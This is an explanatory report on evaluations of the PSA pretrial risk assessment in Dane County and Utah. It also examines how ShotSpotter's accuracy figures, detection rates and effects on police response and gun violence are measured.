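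*Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the use of risk assessment as "highly variable" among Virginia's judges, even though others had held the state up as a national model. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing score in 2020, but judges overwhelmingly ignored it, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023).

### The missing outcomes

Studies like these can show whether judges changed their decisions and whether crime fell, but it is much harder to find out whether the decisions became more accurate. Suppose a judge sets bail that a defendant can't pay, so he waits in jail for trial. He commits no new crime, but nobody can observe what he would have done if the judge had released him. The court's records would look the same whether the decision prevented a robbery or jailed a harmless man for months.

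Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions select which outcomes (or "labels") appear in the data. Comparing rearrest rates among released defendants doesn't solve it, because a very strict judge releases only the safest people. Few of them are rearrested, so the judge looks good at predicting risk.

Researchers avoided part of the problem by running a randomized trial in Dane County, which includes Madison. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they randomized whether the commissioner at a defendant's first hearing received the PSA report. They then followed the defendants for two years. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), written by the trial's own team, shows how to compare errors in the two groups even though many outcomes are missing. The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers for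 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Commissioner doesn't see the score | Commissioner sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, later rearrested | 150 | 145 |
| No cash bail, not rearrested | 600 | 615 |
| Cash bail, so the outcome without bail is unknown | 250 | 240 |

A judge can err by releasing someone who is then rearrested, or by setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The table shows 150 mistaken releases without the score and 145 with it. Nobody can count the cases of needless bail directly. But defendants were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each group, *N*, would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. Needless bail therefore went to *N* − 600 people without the score and *N* − 615 with it, which is 15 fewer whatever *N* is. Together with the 5 fewer mistaken releases, this means the score prevented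 20 errors per 1,000 defendants in this example, though the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the bail decision. That may not be quite true in Dane County, because the recommendations also covered supervision, and commissioners could order drug tests or tell defendants to stay away from certain people. The analysis left those conditions out.

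### What happened in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that seeing the PSA did not significantly change the error rate. But commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 76 percent of cases when they could see it, compared with 70 percent when they couldn't. They set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the tool had more effect on who got cash bail than on how many people did. An earlier analysis by the same team found that women received more lenient decisions when the commissioner saw the score, while decisions for men hardly changed, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

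*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presented the final results in January 2024. ("DMF" is the local decision-making framework.) The scores again shifted decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 58 percent avoided cash bail when the commissioner did not see the score, compared with 45 percent when the commissioner did. Most of the difference came from more defendants being given bail of $500 or less.

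The shift made no detectable difference to the final outcomes. Police rearrested 28 percent of defendants whose commissioner had the PSA and 27 percent of the others. The researchers also found no significant differences in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The interim data covered about 40 percent of the cases enrolled, so the full trial had perhaps 4,700. At that size, the margin of error on the difference in rearrest rates would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. The trial could have missed a small benefit, though probably not a large one, so Danser and colleagues' conclusion that the tool "simply had no effect" is a little too strong.

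The design could also have hidden some of the effect. The same commissioners worked with and without the score, and they may have applied what they learned from it in hearings where they did not have it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from Dane County to simulate how judges' reactions to a score can distort this kind of estimate.

The county decided to give commissioners the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody without waiting for the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that commissioners would receive it from January 2020, four years before the final report. The county was open about the results, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* quotes the finding that the tool "failed to achieve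 hoped-for improvements".

### Utah: more releases, no clear rise in rearrests

The latest results come from a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which was partly funded by Arnold Ventures, analyzed 9,855 first arrests. Utah judges make the first release decision without a hearing, using paper files. As in Wisconsin, the PSA was included in a random selection of files.

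The table below combines the decisions published for the two trials.

| | Dane County: not seen | Dane County: seen | Utah: not seen | Utah: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended no cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge set no cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The PSA's recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than the tool, while Utah's judges were far stricter. In Utah, seeing the PSA raised the share of defendants who avoided cash bail by about 5 percentage points. In the combined published figures, police rearrested about 16 percent of defendants within two years when the judge had no PSA and 17 percent when the judge had one. That difference is within the margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

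This is the most encouraging randomized result for the PSA so far, at least for anyone who thinks courts use cash bail too much. Imai and colleagues are more cautious about whether decisions improved. They compared the two groups of judges under different weights for the harm of cash bail, new crimes and the regret of having made the wrong decision. Judges who saw the PSA tended to do better when cash bail was treated as very harmful. Under other weights, judges without the PSA did better or the comparison was inconclusive. The calculations also assume that the files contain everything relevant that the judges knew, which is more believable in Utah than in a court where judges meet the defendant.

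Results from the Iowa counties are harder to find. The trials there were planned to start in about 2018, with two years of randomization and two of follow-up, but as of December 2026, Imai's publication list includes no paper on them.

### Did judges spoil the results by overriding the scores?

Supporters of the PSA can reply that a tool can't help judges who ignore it. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* attributes better outcomes to using the tool together with other pretrial reforms. According to the *PSA Scoring App* website, the PSA supports better outcomes when courts use it "responsibly and with fidelity". On this view, the weak results are evidence about judges but little evidence about the scores.

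Release rates rose less than they could have largely because judges didn't follow the recommendations. In Kentucky, the rate rose 4 percentage points, but would have risen 37 if judges had followed them. In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants, and judges who saw that recommendation followed it just over a quarter of the time. Many more people would have avoided bail if judges had complied, but following any lenient rule would raise release rates, even a rule that ignored risk. Evaluating the score therefore requires knowing whether following it would also have reduced judges' mistakes.

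Dane County offers a partial test, because the researchers had the PSA's recommendation even for the 943 cases in which the commissioner didn't. In 195 of these cases, the commissioner set no cash bail although the PSA recommended it, and in 89 the commissioner set cash bail although the PSA recommended against it. The records show what the 195 defendants did next, but not what the 89 would have done without cash bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of possible results, from least to most favorable to the PSA.

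A simplified calculation shows why that range is informative. Even if all 89 of the commissioners' extra bail decisions were needless, following the PSA would still have led to more needless bail unless police had rearrested more than half of the 195. The rearrest rate in the whole sample was 25 percent. In the full analysis, the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced significantly more needless bail than the commissioners did, with no clear reduction in mistaken releases. Someone who considers a mistaken release much worse than needless bail might still be unsure whether to prefer the commissioners or the PSA, but the researchers found no weighting of the two errors under which the PSA alone was clearly better.

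This result is stronger evidence against the recommendations than against the scores, because Dane County chose the table that converted scores into recommendations. A more lenient table would have led to less needless bail, but it probably wouldn't have made the tool effective, because the scores didn't separate defendants well. Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The gap may be small partly because high scorers got stricter conditions, which could have kept more of them coming back.

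The researchers' other explanation is that bail did little. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if the court demanded a small amount. The other 95 percent would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If commissioners had followed the PSA in all 943 cases, the share of defendants with cash bail would have risen from 25 to 36 percent. If bail changed the behavior of 5 percent of them, those 11 additional bail decisions would have prevented about half a rearrest per 100 defendants. The 5 percent figure is uncertain, and the researchers call both explanations best guesses. But if the figure is roughly right, commissioners' failure to follow the PSA was not the main reason that rearrests didn't fall.

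Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, would have done better. They gave it the same facts about each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have set more needless bail than the commissioners. Newer models might do better, but they would face the same limit if bail deters so few people.

A more accurate risk score would not remove that limit, because it would still estimate only what a defendant will do if released, and a judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Imai and colleagues give the example of two defendants who would both be rearrested after release. Bail would stop the first from committing a crime, but the second would commit one either way. A risk score does not distinguish between them, and neither does a validation study that measures only whether high scorers reoffend.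 Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that is meant to separate such defendants, but so far they have developed only the framework for one.

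## What does ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy figure measure?

SoundThinking advertises 97 percent accuracy for ShotSpotter, counting an alert as correct unless a customer reports a mistake. Its critics count only the alerts that police could confirm. In Chicago and New York records, officers found evidence of gunfire after roughly 8 to 20 percent of alerts. Police often never learn whether a loud bang was a gunshot. The figures don't contradict each other, because most alerts are neither confirmed nor reported as mistakes.

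### From a bang to a patrol car

SoundThinking typically installs 15 to 20 microphones per square mile, on light poles and similar structures. When several of them pick up the same bang, software works out where it came from by comparing arrival times. Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so

difference in distance = 340 meters × difference in arrival time in seconds.

If one microphone records a gunshot a second before another, the source was about 340 meters closer to the first. That narrows the source to a curve on the map, and a third microphone adds curves that cross the first one near the source. In a city, sound bounces off buildings and arrives late, which shifts the estimate. The company aims to locate gunshots to within 25 meters. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* lists much larger errors, including one of a mile and a half in a murder case in Rochester,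 New York. Its author, Brendan Max, heads the forensic science division of the Cook County, Illinois, public defender's office, so he has a professional interest in challenging this evidence.

The software also classifies the sound as gunfire or not, and a human reviewer can overrule it. According to a confidential company document that the Associated Press obtained, reviewers consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". SoundThinking says reviewers train for two months and must detect gunfire with 99 percent accuracy.

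Reviewers do much of the sorting. In eleven months of 2021, according to a company letter that Max cites, the software classified 691,392 sounds in Chicago as gunfire and reviewers rejected 648,332 of them, or 94 percent. (The Associated Press reports a company estimate from the same year that reviewers reverse the software 10 percent of the time, but the two figures presumably count different things.) Max treats the 94 percent as a sign that either the software or the reviewers must be making many errors. But a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean the system as a whole is inaccurate, because a first filter can reasonably pass anything that might be a gunshot for people to check.

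Reviewers have to be extremely accurate to keep precision high. If they classified 99 percent of gunshots and 99 percent of other noises correctly, about 6,500 of the 43,060 alerts they approved in Chicago would be harmless noises, and precision would be about 85 percent. If both rates were 97 percent, precision would be about 53 percent. Many of the rejected sounds may be easy to recognize, in which case reviewers would do better than this.

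In Chicago, an approved alert goes to a police analyst, who contacts the city's emergency dispatch office, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Dispatchers give the alert an event number and send a car with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. The New York City Comptroller found that in New York in June 2023, on average, alerts reached police 43 seconds after the sound, dispatchers took another 50 seconds to assign officers, and the officers arrived three minutes later. Officers look for victims, witnesses and shell casings, then report an outcome. Most of what outsiders know about ShotSpotter's false alerts comes from the outcomes officers report.

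### Where the 97 percent comes from

The best-known courtroom testimony about ShotSpotter's accuracy concerns an older figure, the 80 percent that the company guaranteed customers in 2017. Paul Greene, a forensic analyst at the company, testified in a San Francisco shooting trial that year that the guarantee came from "our sales and marketing department, not our engineers", according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a 'marketing' ploy* (2017). He also testified that nobody had retested the 46 sensors in the neighborhood of the shooting since their installation, despite new buildings and taller trees.

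Chief executive Ralph Clark replied that the 80 percent was a kind of subscription warranty and that actual performance was usually far better. That distinction is fair, since a company may promise less than it expects to deliver. Greene's testimony shows that the guarantee did not come from an engineering test, but it does not show how the company later arrived at 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure comes from SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, which tallied its own errors and paid consultants to check the result. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) gives an accuracy of 97.69 percent for 2019 to 2021, when the system sent 672,496 alerts across all customers. A later audit by Edgeworth Economics, a sister company of Edgeworth Analytics, gives 97.63 percent for 2022, when the system sent another 270,367 alerts. Both firms compared SoundThinking's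 counts with samples of the monthly scorecards it sends customers, and redid the arithmetic. Neither firm listened to recordings or visited the scenes of alerts.

When a customer reports a possible error, SoundThinking's staff review the incident and reach one of five conclusions:

- There was no gunfire, so the alert was false.
- There was gunfire, and the system picked it up but dismissed it.
- There was gunfire, and the system missed it entirely.
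- The alert was real but more than 25 meters from the true location.
- The customer was wrong, or the shot was one that the system isn't meant to detect, such as a shot indoors.

False alerts accounted for only 0.36 of the 2.3 percentage points of error from 2019 to 2021. Most of the errors in the tally must therefore be real shootings that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place. Police are most likely to notice these errors because a victim or a 911 caller draws their attention to them. An officer who responds to an alert and finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the system made a mistake.

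SoundThinking describes the accuracy measure in its contracts in words that amount to this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (false alerts + missed shootings) ÷ (all alerts + missed shootings).

In practice, the 97 percent figure accounts only for the false alerts and missed shootings that someone has reported. An alert that nobody complains about counts as correct, even if nobody checked it. The company, then called ShotSpotter, said on its website that the figure was "derived directly from police department reporting".

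Chicago is an example of how few errors a customer may report. According to Max, the company produced 27 notices in response to a subpoena for every request the city had sent in 2020 to reclassify a sound. The inspector general's monthly counts for that year add up to 34,167 alerts. If those notices covered every mistake, ShotSpotter was wrong in fewer than one in a thousand alerts. But police recorded evidence of a gun crime after fewer than one in ten alerts that year.

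SoundThinking answers that customers have a reason to report errors, because their fees go down if accuracy falls below 90 percent. This incentive is weak, because the officer at the scene doesn't receive the discount, and a city whose score is well above 90 percent wouldn't get it by reporting a few more mistakes.

Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely report errors were inflating the result. When it left out the 10 percent of customers that reported errors least often, accuracy for 2019 fell from 97.39 to 96.65 percent. When it instead assumed that those customers had as many errors as the customer at the 10th percentile, the figure again moved by less than a point. But the customer at the 10th percentile also reports very few errors. The tests show that a few customers with unusually low reporting don't distort the average, but they can't show how many errors are missing if nearly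 all customers report only a small share of them.

New York's contract leaves out false alerts altogether. According to the New York City Comptroller, it measures performance as

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 105 ÷ 135, or 78 percent. A false alert raises the score as much as a correct one, so another 165 alerts set off by passing trucks would have raised it to 90 percent and met the target.

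The sampled months fit that pattern. The comptroller's auditors chose July 2022 because ShotSpotter's contract score was at its lowest, yet of the eight months they examined, it had the highest share of confirmed alerts and the fewest alerts overall. The national average also doesn't show local failures. In Manhattan, ShotSpotter scored below 90 percent in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, which the company attributed to noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem. By early 2023, ShotSpotter was above 90 percent in every borough.

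### What police found at the scene

Outsiders have used police records to count how often officers found evidence after an alert. In 2024, Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization that wants New York to drop ShotSpotter, obtained the longest series of this data through a public records request. The table shows it alongside the two official audits.

| Source | Period | Alerts | Alerts with evidence |
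|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 4,556 (9.1%) |
| New York City Comptroller | Eight months of 2022 and 2023 | 8,317 | 1,055 (12.7%) |
| Brooklyn Defender Services | March 2015 to August 2024 | 75,266 | 16.57% |

*Chicago counted evidence of a gun crime. New York counted evidence of gunfire.*

Chicago's 9.1 percent is probably a little too low. Only 41,830 of the 50,176 alerts had a recorded outcome, and the 4,556 gun crimes are 10.9 percent of those. The inspector general also kept up to 8,379 records that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, so some incidents may be counted more than once. That number is very close to the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, so many of those alerts may be duplicates, which would make 10.9 percent the fairer figure. Officers recorded by far the most common outcome, used for 29,480 alerts, under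 a catch-all code for "other police service" that doesn't distinguish a firecracker from a shooting that left no trace.

In May 2021, lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center published a similar analysis in a court brief supporting a defendant who wanted a hearing on ShotSpotter's reliability. They found that 89 percent of alerts led police to no gun crime and 86 percent led to no crime report at all, according to a University of Michigan briefing (2026). Their data ran from July 2019 to April 2021 and came from the same dispatch office as the inspector general's, so the two analyses largely cover the same alerts. Edgeworth published a critique of the MacArthur study in July 2021, in the same announcement as its first check of the 97 percent figure, according to Edgeworth Analytics.

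The two New York results also overlap, because both use the police department's tracking spreadsheet. In the eight months the comptroller examined, the share of alerts that police could not confirm ranged from 80 to 92 percent. The spreadsheet records only what officers established in their first investigation. Police told the auditors that later evidence sometimes confirms a shooting, but they don't track how often.

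In June 2023, New York police sorted ShotSpotter alerts into more categories than Chicago police did. Of 940 alerts, they confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (the auditors give firecrackers as an example), and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. Unfounded alerts made up 5 percent of the total, about 14 times the false alert rate in Edgeworth's audits. This suggests that police recognize many more false alerts than SoundThinking counts, although one month in one city can't establish a national rate. New York's contract gives the department no financial reason to report false alerts to the company.

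"Confirmed" is also a looser standard than it may sound. Police in New York could confirm an alert because someone called 911 to report shots, even if officers found nothing at the scene. A firework can both trigger an alert and lead someone to report gunfire, so some confirmed alerts may be false.

### Between 13 and 97 percent

SoundThinking answered the New York audit much as it had answered Chicago's, saying that shooters pick up casings and witnesses leave. In its letter, SoundThinking (2024) added that revolvers don't eject casings, that when someone shoots from a car the casings stay inside, and that victims and witnesses often refuse to talk. Many alerts come at night, when officers can't get footage from private cameras. The company also attached recordings of alerts that police had never confirmed, and said anyone could recognize them as gunfire.

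All of this is plausible. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* also correctly says that Chicago's audit examined how police used the tool, not how well it worked. But the company picked the recordings, so they show that some unconfirmed alerts were real without showing how many. Max adds that the three gun models most common in Chicago crimes are all semi-automatics, which do eject casings.

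Two honest ways of counting the same alerts can give very different results. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts. Police confirm 130 as gunfire and report 30 to the company as false. Nobody knows what caused the other 840.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 130 are confirmed as gunfire, 30 are known mistakes and 840 are unknown. The vendor counts all the unknown alerts as gunfire and reports 97 percent accuracy, while a critic who counts none of them reports 13 percent. True precision could be anywhere between the two. New York's actual counts for June 2023 give almost the same range, from 13 to 95 percent.

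Resolving the dispute depends on knowing how often police find evidence when someone has fired a gun. If they always find it, only the 130 confirmed alerts out of 1,000 were real, but if they find it half the time, about 260 were.

| Share of real shootings where police find evidence | Real shootings among 1,000 alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 130 | 13% |
| 50% | 260 | 26% |
| 25% | 520 | 52% |
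| 13.4% | 970 | 97% |

If SoundThinking's 97 percent figure is right, police find no evidence at six or seven of every eight real shootings, even when they arrive within minutes at a location the company says is accurate to within 25 meters. This is possible, but it would also count against the product, because SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter partly as a way to find more shell casings.

Some evidence lowers the upper end of the range. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts found that 16 percent of Boston's alerts came from fireworks, backfiring vehicles, construction and other ordinary sounds, according to Brooklyn Defender Services. If that count is right, precision in Boston was at most 84 percent. In New York, alerts roughly triple around July 4 and rise by even more around some New Year's Eves, and the confirmation rate drops at both times. Fireworks are the obvious explanation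 for much of the increase, though people also fire guns in celebration.

SoundThinking explains the many alerts with no matching 911 call by claiming that people don't report 75 to 90 percent of gunfire. The research usually cited for this claim, a 2016 Brookings study of Washington, D.C., relied on ShotSpotter data. If some of the alerts without a call were firecrackers, the study counted them as unreported gunfire and its estimate is too high. Among the 122 alerts that New York police confirmed in June 2023, only 33, or 27 percent, had no 911 call. That figure is too low, because a call is one of the things that can confirm an alert. The share of real gunfire that people don't report is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

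### Shootings without an alert

Precision does not account for the shootings that a system misses. In 2024, Type Investigations and the newspaper South Side Weekly checked how many known shootings in Chicago had set off an alert. They used police records of homicides, nonfatal shootings and reckless gunfire in the covered districts from January 2023 to August 2024, excluding shootings indoors or inside vehicles. For each shooting, they looked for an alert within half a mile and one hour. These limits are very generous, since SoundThinking promises in its contracts to provide a location within 25 meters in less than a minute, and an unrelated alert in a busy neighborhood could easily fall within the wider limits.

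Even so, only about 78 percent of the incidents had an alert. The monthly rate ranged from 70 percent in July 2023 to 86 percent in February 2023 and never reached the 90 percent in the contract. At least 180 homicides and more than 600 nonfatal shootings had no alert. According to an internal company email, the system missed a 55-round shooting in 2022 because nearby sensors weren't working properly.

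For homicides and nonfatal shootings alone, the detection rate was 70 percent, which is probably the better estimate. Police usually learn that someone has been shot whether or not a microphone picked up the gunfire. They may learn about reckless gunfire that hits nobody only from a ShotSpotter alert, so when the system misses such gunfire, it tends not to appear in the records. In the Durham pilot, ShotSpotter sent alerts for only half of the incidents with a victim, which suggests an even lower rate.

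The Chicago police department's own spreadsheet, which it gave the reporters, shows no ShotSpotter alert for 41 percent of fatal and nonfatal shootings in the covered area. That 41 percent may include indoor shootings, which the system isn't meant to detect. Small-caliber guns and silencers could account for some other misses, but the reporters note that both are rare in Chicago's gun crime.

SoundThinking called the analysis selective and said that Chicago police had never found the company in breach of its contract, although the city would have saved money by finding a breach. The company could have met its contract even if the reporters' count of missed shootings is right. Chicago received more than 70,000 alerts in those 20 months, so if police had reported all of the roughly 1,200 missed incidents that the reporters found, a formula like New York's would still give 70,000 ÷ 71,200, or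 about 98 percent.

The score stays high because its denominator is alerts instead of known shootings. It would equal the detection rate only if every alert were a real shooting and police knew about every miss. The reporters counted somewhat more than 5,000 known outdoor gun crimes in the same period, and there were about 14 times as many alerts. Either Chicago had an enormous amount of gunfire that left no other record, or many of the alerts were false. Nobody can convert the contract score into a detection rate without knowing which is true.

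### What would narrow the range

Live-fire tests are the most direct way to measure missed shots and location errors, because the testers know when and where each gun was fired. According to Max, the company's most recent published test took place in parking lots and playing fields on a quiet autumn night, with more microphones than usual. The test didn't measure false alerts. A 2011 test of a rival system called SECURES, in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia, came closer to what a buyer needs. The US Justice Department and an outside center ran it and set off firecrackers as well as guns to see which sounds the system misclassified. Its organizers warned that each police department would still have to test on its own streets. A live-fire test alone can't measure precision, because precision depends on how many fireworks and backfires there are in a neighborhood.

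To estimate precision, a city could thoroughly search the sites of a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, in daylight and with metal detectors. It could learn more from a few weeks of these searches than from nine years of routine records like New York's. Suppose it picks 200 of the 840 unknown alerts in the example and finds fresh casings or bullet damage at 60. That rate, 30 percent, suggests about 252 more real shootings among the 840. The lower end of the range would rise from 13 percent to about 38 percent, give or take five points.

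The search crews would also miss some casings, but a city can measure how many. If testers secretly placed casings at other sites and the crews found 80 percent of them, the estimate would rise to about 45 percent. That would still leave out revolvers and shots from cars. Cameras could help with those. They can also identify false alerts, which a search for casings can't do, by showing someone lighting a firework at the time of the alert, for example. The city would need to collect footage for a random sample of alerts, including footage from private owners the next day, rather than rely on what officers find at night.

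The cheapest test would be for SoundThinking to give its reviewers a mix of recorded sounds whose causes are known, without telling them which were gunshots, and have an outside laboratory score the answers. Max notes that fingerprint examiners used to claim they never made mistakes, until a large study of this kind measured how often they did. Testing SoundThinking's reviewers this way would replace the guessed error rates in the Chicago calculation with measured ones.

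## Did gunshot detection bring fewer shootings or more solved cases?

Most studies of ShotSpotter show no clear fall in gun violence, and researchers have found almost no evidence that it helps police solve more shootings. Few people notice the microphones, so the devices themselves are unlikely to deter anyone. To reduce shootings, ShotSpotter has to alert police to gunfire that nobody reports and get them to the scene sooner. Police then have to find more casings, guns and wounded people, and make more arrests as a result, so that in time fewer people risk firing a gun. Researchers have found fairly good evidence for the early steps.

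The largest evaluation, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), covers Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago. It received about $500,000 from the US Justice Department's research arm. George Mohler, one of the three lead investigators, also co-founded PredPol. The researchers measured each step separately, from police response to shootings and solved cases. Another evaluation, described by the Police Foundation (2021), found no improvement in murders, shootings or solved cases but had no data on response times or evidence. Its researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the system had failed to speed up the police or whether faster police made no difference.

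### More gunfire comes to police attention

The Durham pilot gives the clearest count of how many gunfire incidents ShotSpotter detects that 911 callers don't report. Its evaluators, Philip Cook and Adam Soliman, counted 1,447 reports of gunfire in the pilot area. According to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor, 57 percent came only from ShotSpotter, 28 percent only from 911 callers and 15 percent from both. Police confirmed 282 incidents, of which about 73 (26 percent) were reported only by ShotSpotter. ShotSpotter therefore raised the number of confirmed incidents by roughly a third, from 209 to 282. Officers answered about 11 ShotSpotter-only alerts for each one they confirmed.

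That gain is real but smaller than the company implies when it says only 12 percent of gunfire leads to a 911 call. Among the confirmed Durham incidents that ShotSpotter detected, 57 percent also had a call. The figures were 39 and 43 percent in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia, in an earlier study of another company's system that included only alerts with physical evidence. Like the figures for New York's confirmed alerts, these probably overstate how often people report gunfire.

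The study closest to a randomized trial took place in Philadelphia. Ratcliffe and colleagues, who also ran the city's forecasting experiment, put another vendor's sensors at 17 surveillance camera sites and compared them with 17 similar sites, with the sites assigned partly at random. Over eight months, police responses to possible gunfire near the sensors rose 259 percent, but police did not confirm significantly more gunfire.

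### Officers usually reach gunfire sooner

In Kansas City, alerts came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire, according to Eric Piza's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* in Vital City. Alerts also give officers a precise location. Cook told Smart Cities Dive that a 911 caller could be blocks away from the shooting.

Piza and colleagues used GPS records from patrol cars to time the last 500 meters of each trip, where officers lose time searching. For gunfire without a known victim, Kansas City officers spent 267 seconds on this stretch after an alert and 391 after a call. In Chicago the difference was only 10 seconds, with 139 after an alert and 149 after a call. After an alert, officers also stopped closer to the location they were given, by 19 meters in Kansas City and 5 in Chicago. This shows that officers followed the alerts,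 but not that the alerts gave the correct location.

SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026) lists six studies as evidence of faster response. The studies measured several different things.

| City | Figure on the company's list | What the researchers timed | Later steps in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | 93 seconds faster | Alert against first 911 call | No clear change in shootings or solved cases |
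| Winston-Salem | 1.5 minutes against 2.6 | Time until dispatch | 24 percent fewer serious assaults and homicides |
| Durham | 1.2 minutes faster | Median police response, relative to the rest of the city | 7 more incidents with an arrest; effect on violence unknown |
| Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, California | 14 to 26 percent faster in Denver, 15 percent in Richmond, mixed in Milwaukee | Response to alerts against response to 911 calls | No significant rise in arrests; no consistent effect on crime |
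| Camden | 3.7 minutes against 5.4 | Police response to shooting victims | No significant change in deaths |
| Pittsburgh | About 5 minutes faster | Response to alerts against response to 911 calls | No significant reduction in crime |

The Kansas City and Winston-Salem figures cover only the time before officers set off. Most of the others compare alerts with calls, and the incidents behind alerts may happen in different places and at different times from those behind calls. Durham's comparison is stronger because it measures the change in the pilot area against the change elsewhere in the city.

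The list also leaves out less favorable results. In St. Louis, Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn found faster responses under the original system, but slower dispatch and travel for alerts after the city expanded it in 2013. Two studies of Detroit found no meaningful change in response or travel times. Police often seem to reach gunfire scenes a minute or two sooner with gunshot detection, but this isn't guaranteed.

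The company quotes Piza as saying that police get to alerts faster and collect more evidence. In Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime*, he adds that "none of those procedural benefits translated to any public safety gains".

### Other emergencies may wait longer

None of the six studies measures what happens to people who call 911 about something else. Officers searching an empty street for casings cannot answer a call about a beating. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) tested whether ShotSpotter slowed responses to such calls in Chicago, where 12 of the 22 police districts received it between January 2017 and May 2018. They compared changes in response times in those districts with changes in districts that did not have it yet or never got it. The numbers here come from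 their August 2024 draft, and the *Journal of Human Resources* published the article in July 2026.

Their data cover Priority 1 calls, the city's most urgent common category of 911 call, from 2016 to 2022. After ShotSpotter arrived, dispatchers took about a minute (23 percent) longer to find an available officer, and officers reached the caller nearly two minutes (13 percent) later. The results held when the researchers removed calls about gunfire, so the delay affected emergencies in general, although Piza's article describes the study as finding slower responses to "reports of shots fired".

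The delays are consistent with a shortage of officers. Chicago police spent roughly 75 hours of officers' time a day answering about 70 alerts. Dispatch slowed by 27 percent on days with fewer officers on duty and by 14 percent on days with more. During the day shift, when alerts were rarest, officers arrived about as quickly as before. Each additional alert in a district was associated with 6 more seconds to dispatch and 8 more seconds to arrive. At the average of six alerts per district each day, that explains about half of the total delay, so something else may have contributed.

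Arrests after Priority 1 calls also fell by 9 percent. About 3 percent of these calls end in an arrest, so the drop is about three arrests per 1,000 calls. If the 12 districts receive an average number of calls, that would be between 700 and 1,000 fewer arrests a year.

About 45 percent of the study's arrival times are missing, although the dispatch times are complete. Chicago opened new police technology centers around the same time, and the researchers could adjust for them only statistically. The estimates also lose statistical significance when the analysis excludes the districts that never had ShotSpotter, which were generally less violent. Still, the link to staffing and the daily number of alerts makes a coincidence less likely.

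Both sides of the argument over response times can therefore be right. SoundThinking cites Chicago police data showing that officers reached gunfire 2.4 minutes sooner when only ShotSpotter reported it than when only a 911 caller did. Over 70 alerts a day, that would save about 170 minutes. A delay of 1.7 minutes on each of some 880 Priority 1 calls a day would add about 1,500 minutes.

Those totals are a little unfair to ShotSpotter, because without it police would not have responded at all to gunfire nobody reported. In Detroit, the company says, the response time without detection "is never" in about 90 percent of cases. But that benefit depends on how many of the alerts were real gunfire, which remains unresolved despite the 97 percent figure.

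How much gunshot alerts delay other police calls also depends on the size of the system. Durham's pilot led to 2.3 additional police deployments a day and raised deployments at that priority level by about 2 percent citywide, which seems unlikely to have delayed many other calls. Chicago's system was much larger, covering about 137 square miles.

### How the Kansas City researchers built a comparison area

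ShotSpotter covered about 1 percent of Kansas City's land, where 16 percent of the city's shootings took place, so the rest of the city was a poor comparison. Piza and colleagues used a form of synthetic control designed for very small places. They divided the city into 33,848 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, and counted 1,597 of them as covered. They then weighted the uncovered segments so that their weighted total matched the covered ones on 18 features, including earlier shootings, gunfire calls, arrests, poverty and police cameras.

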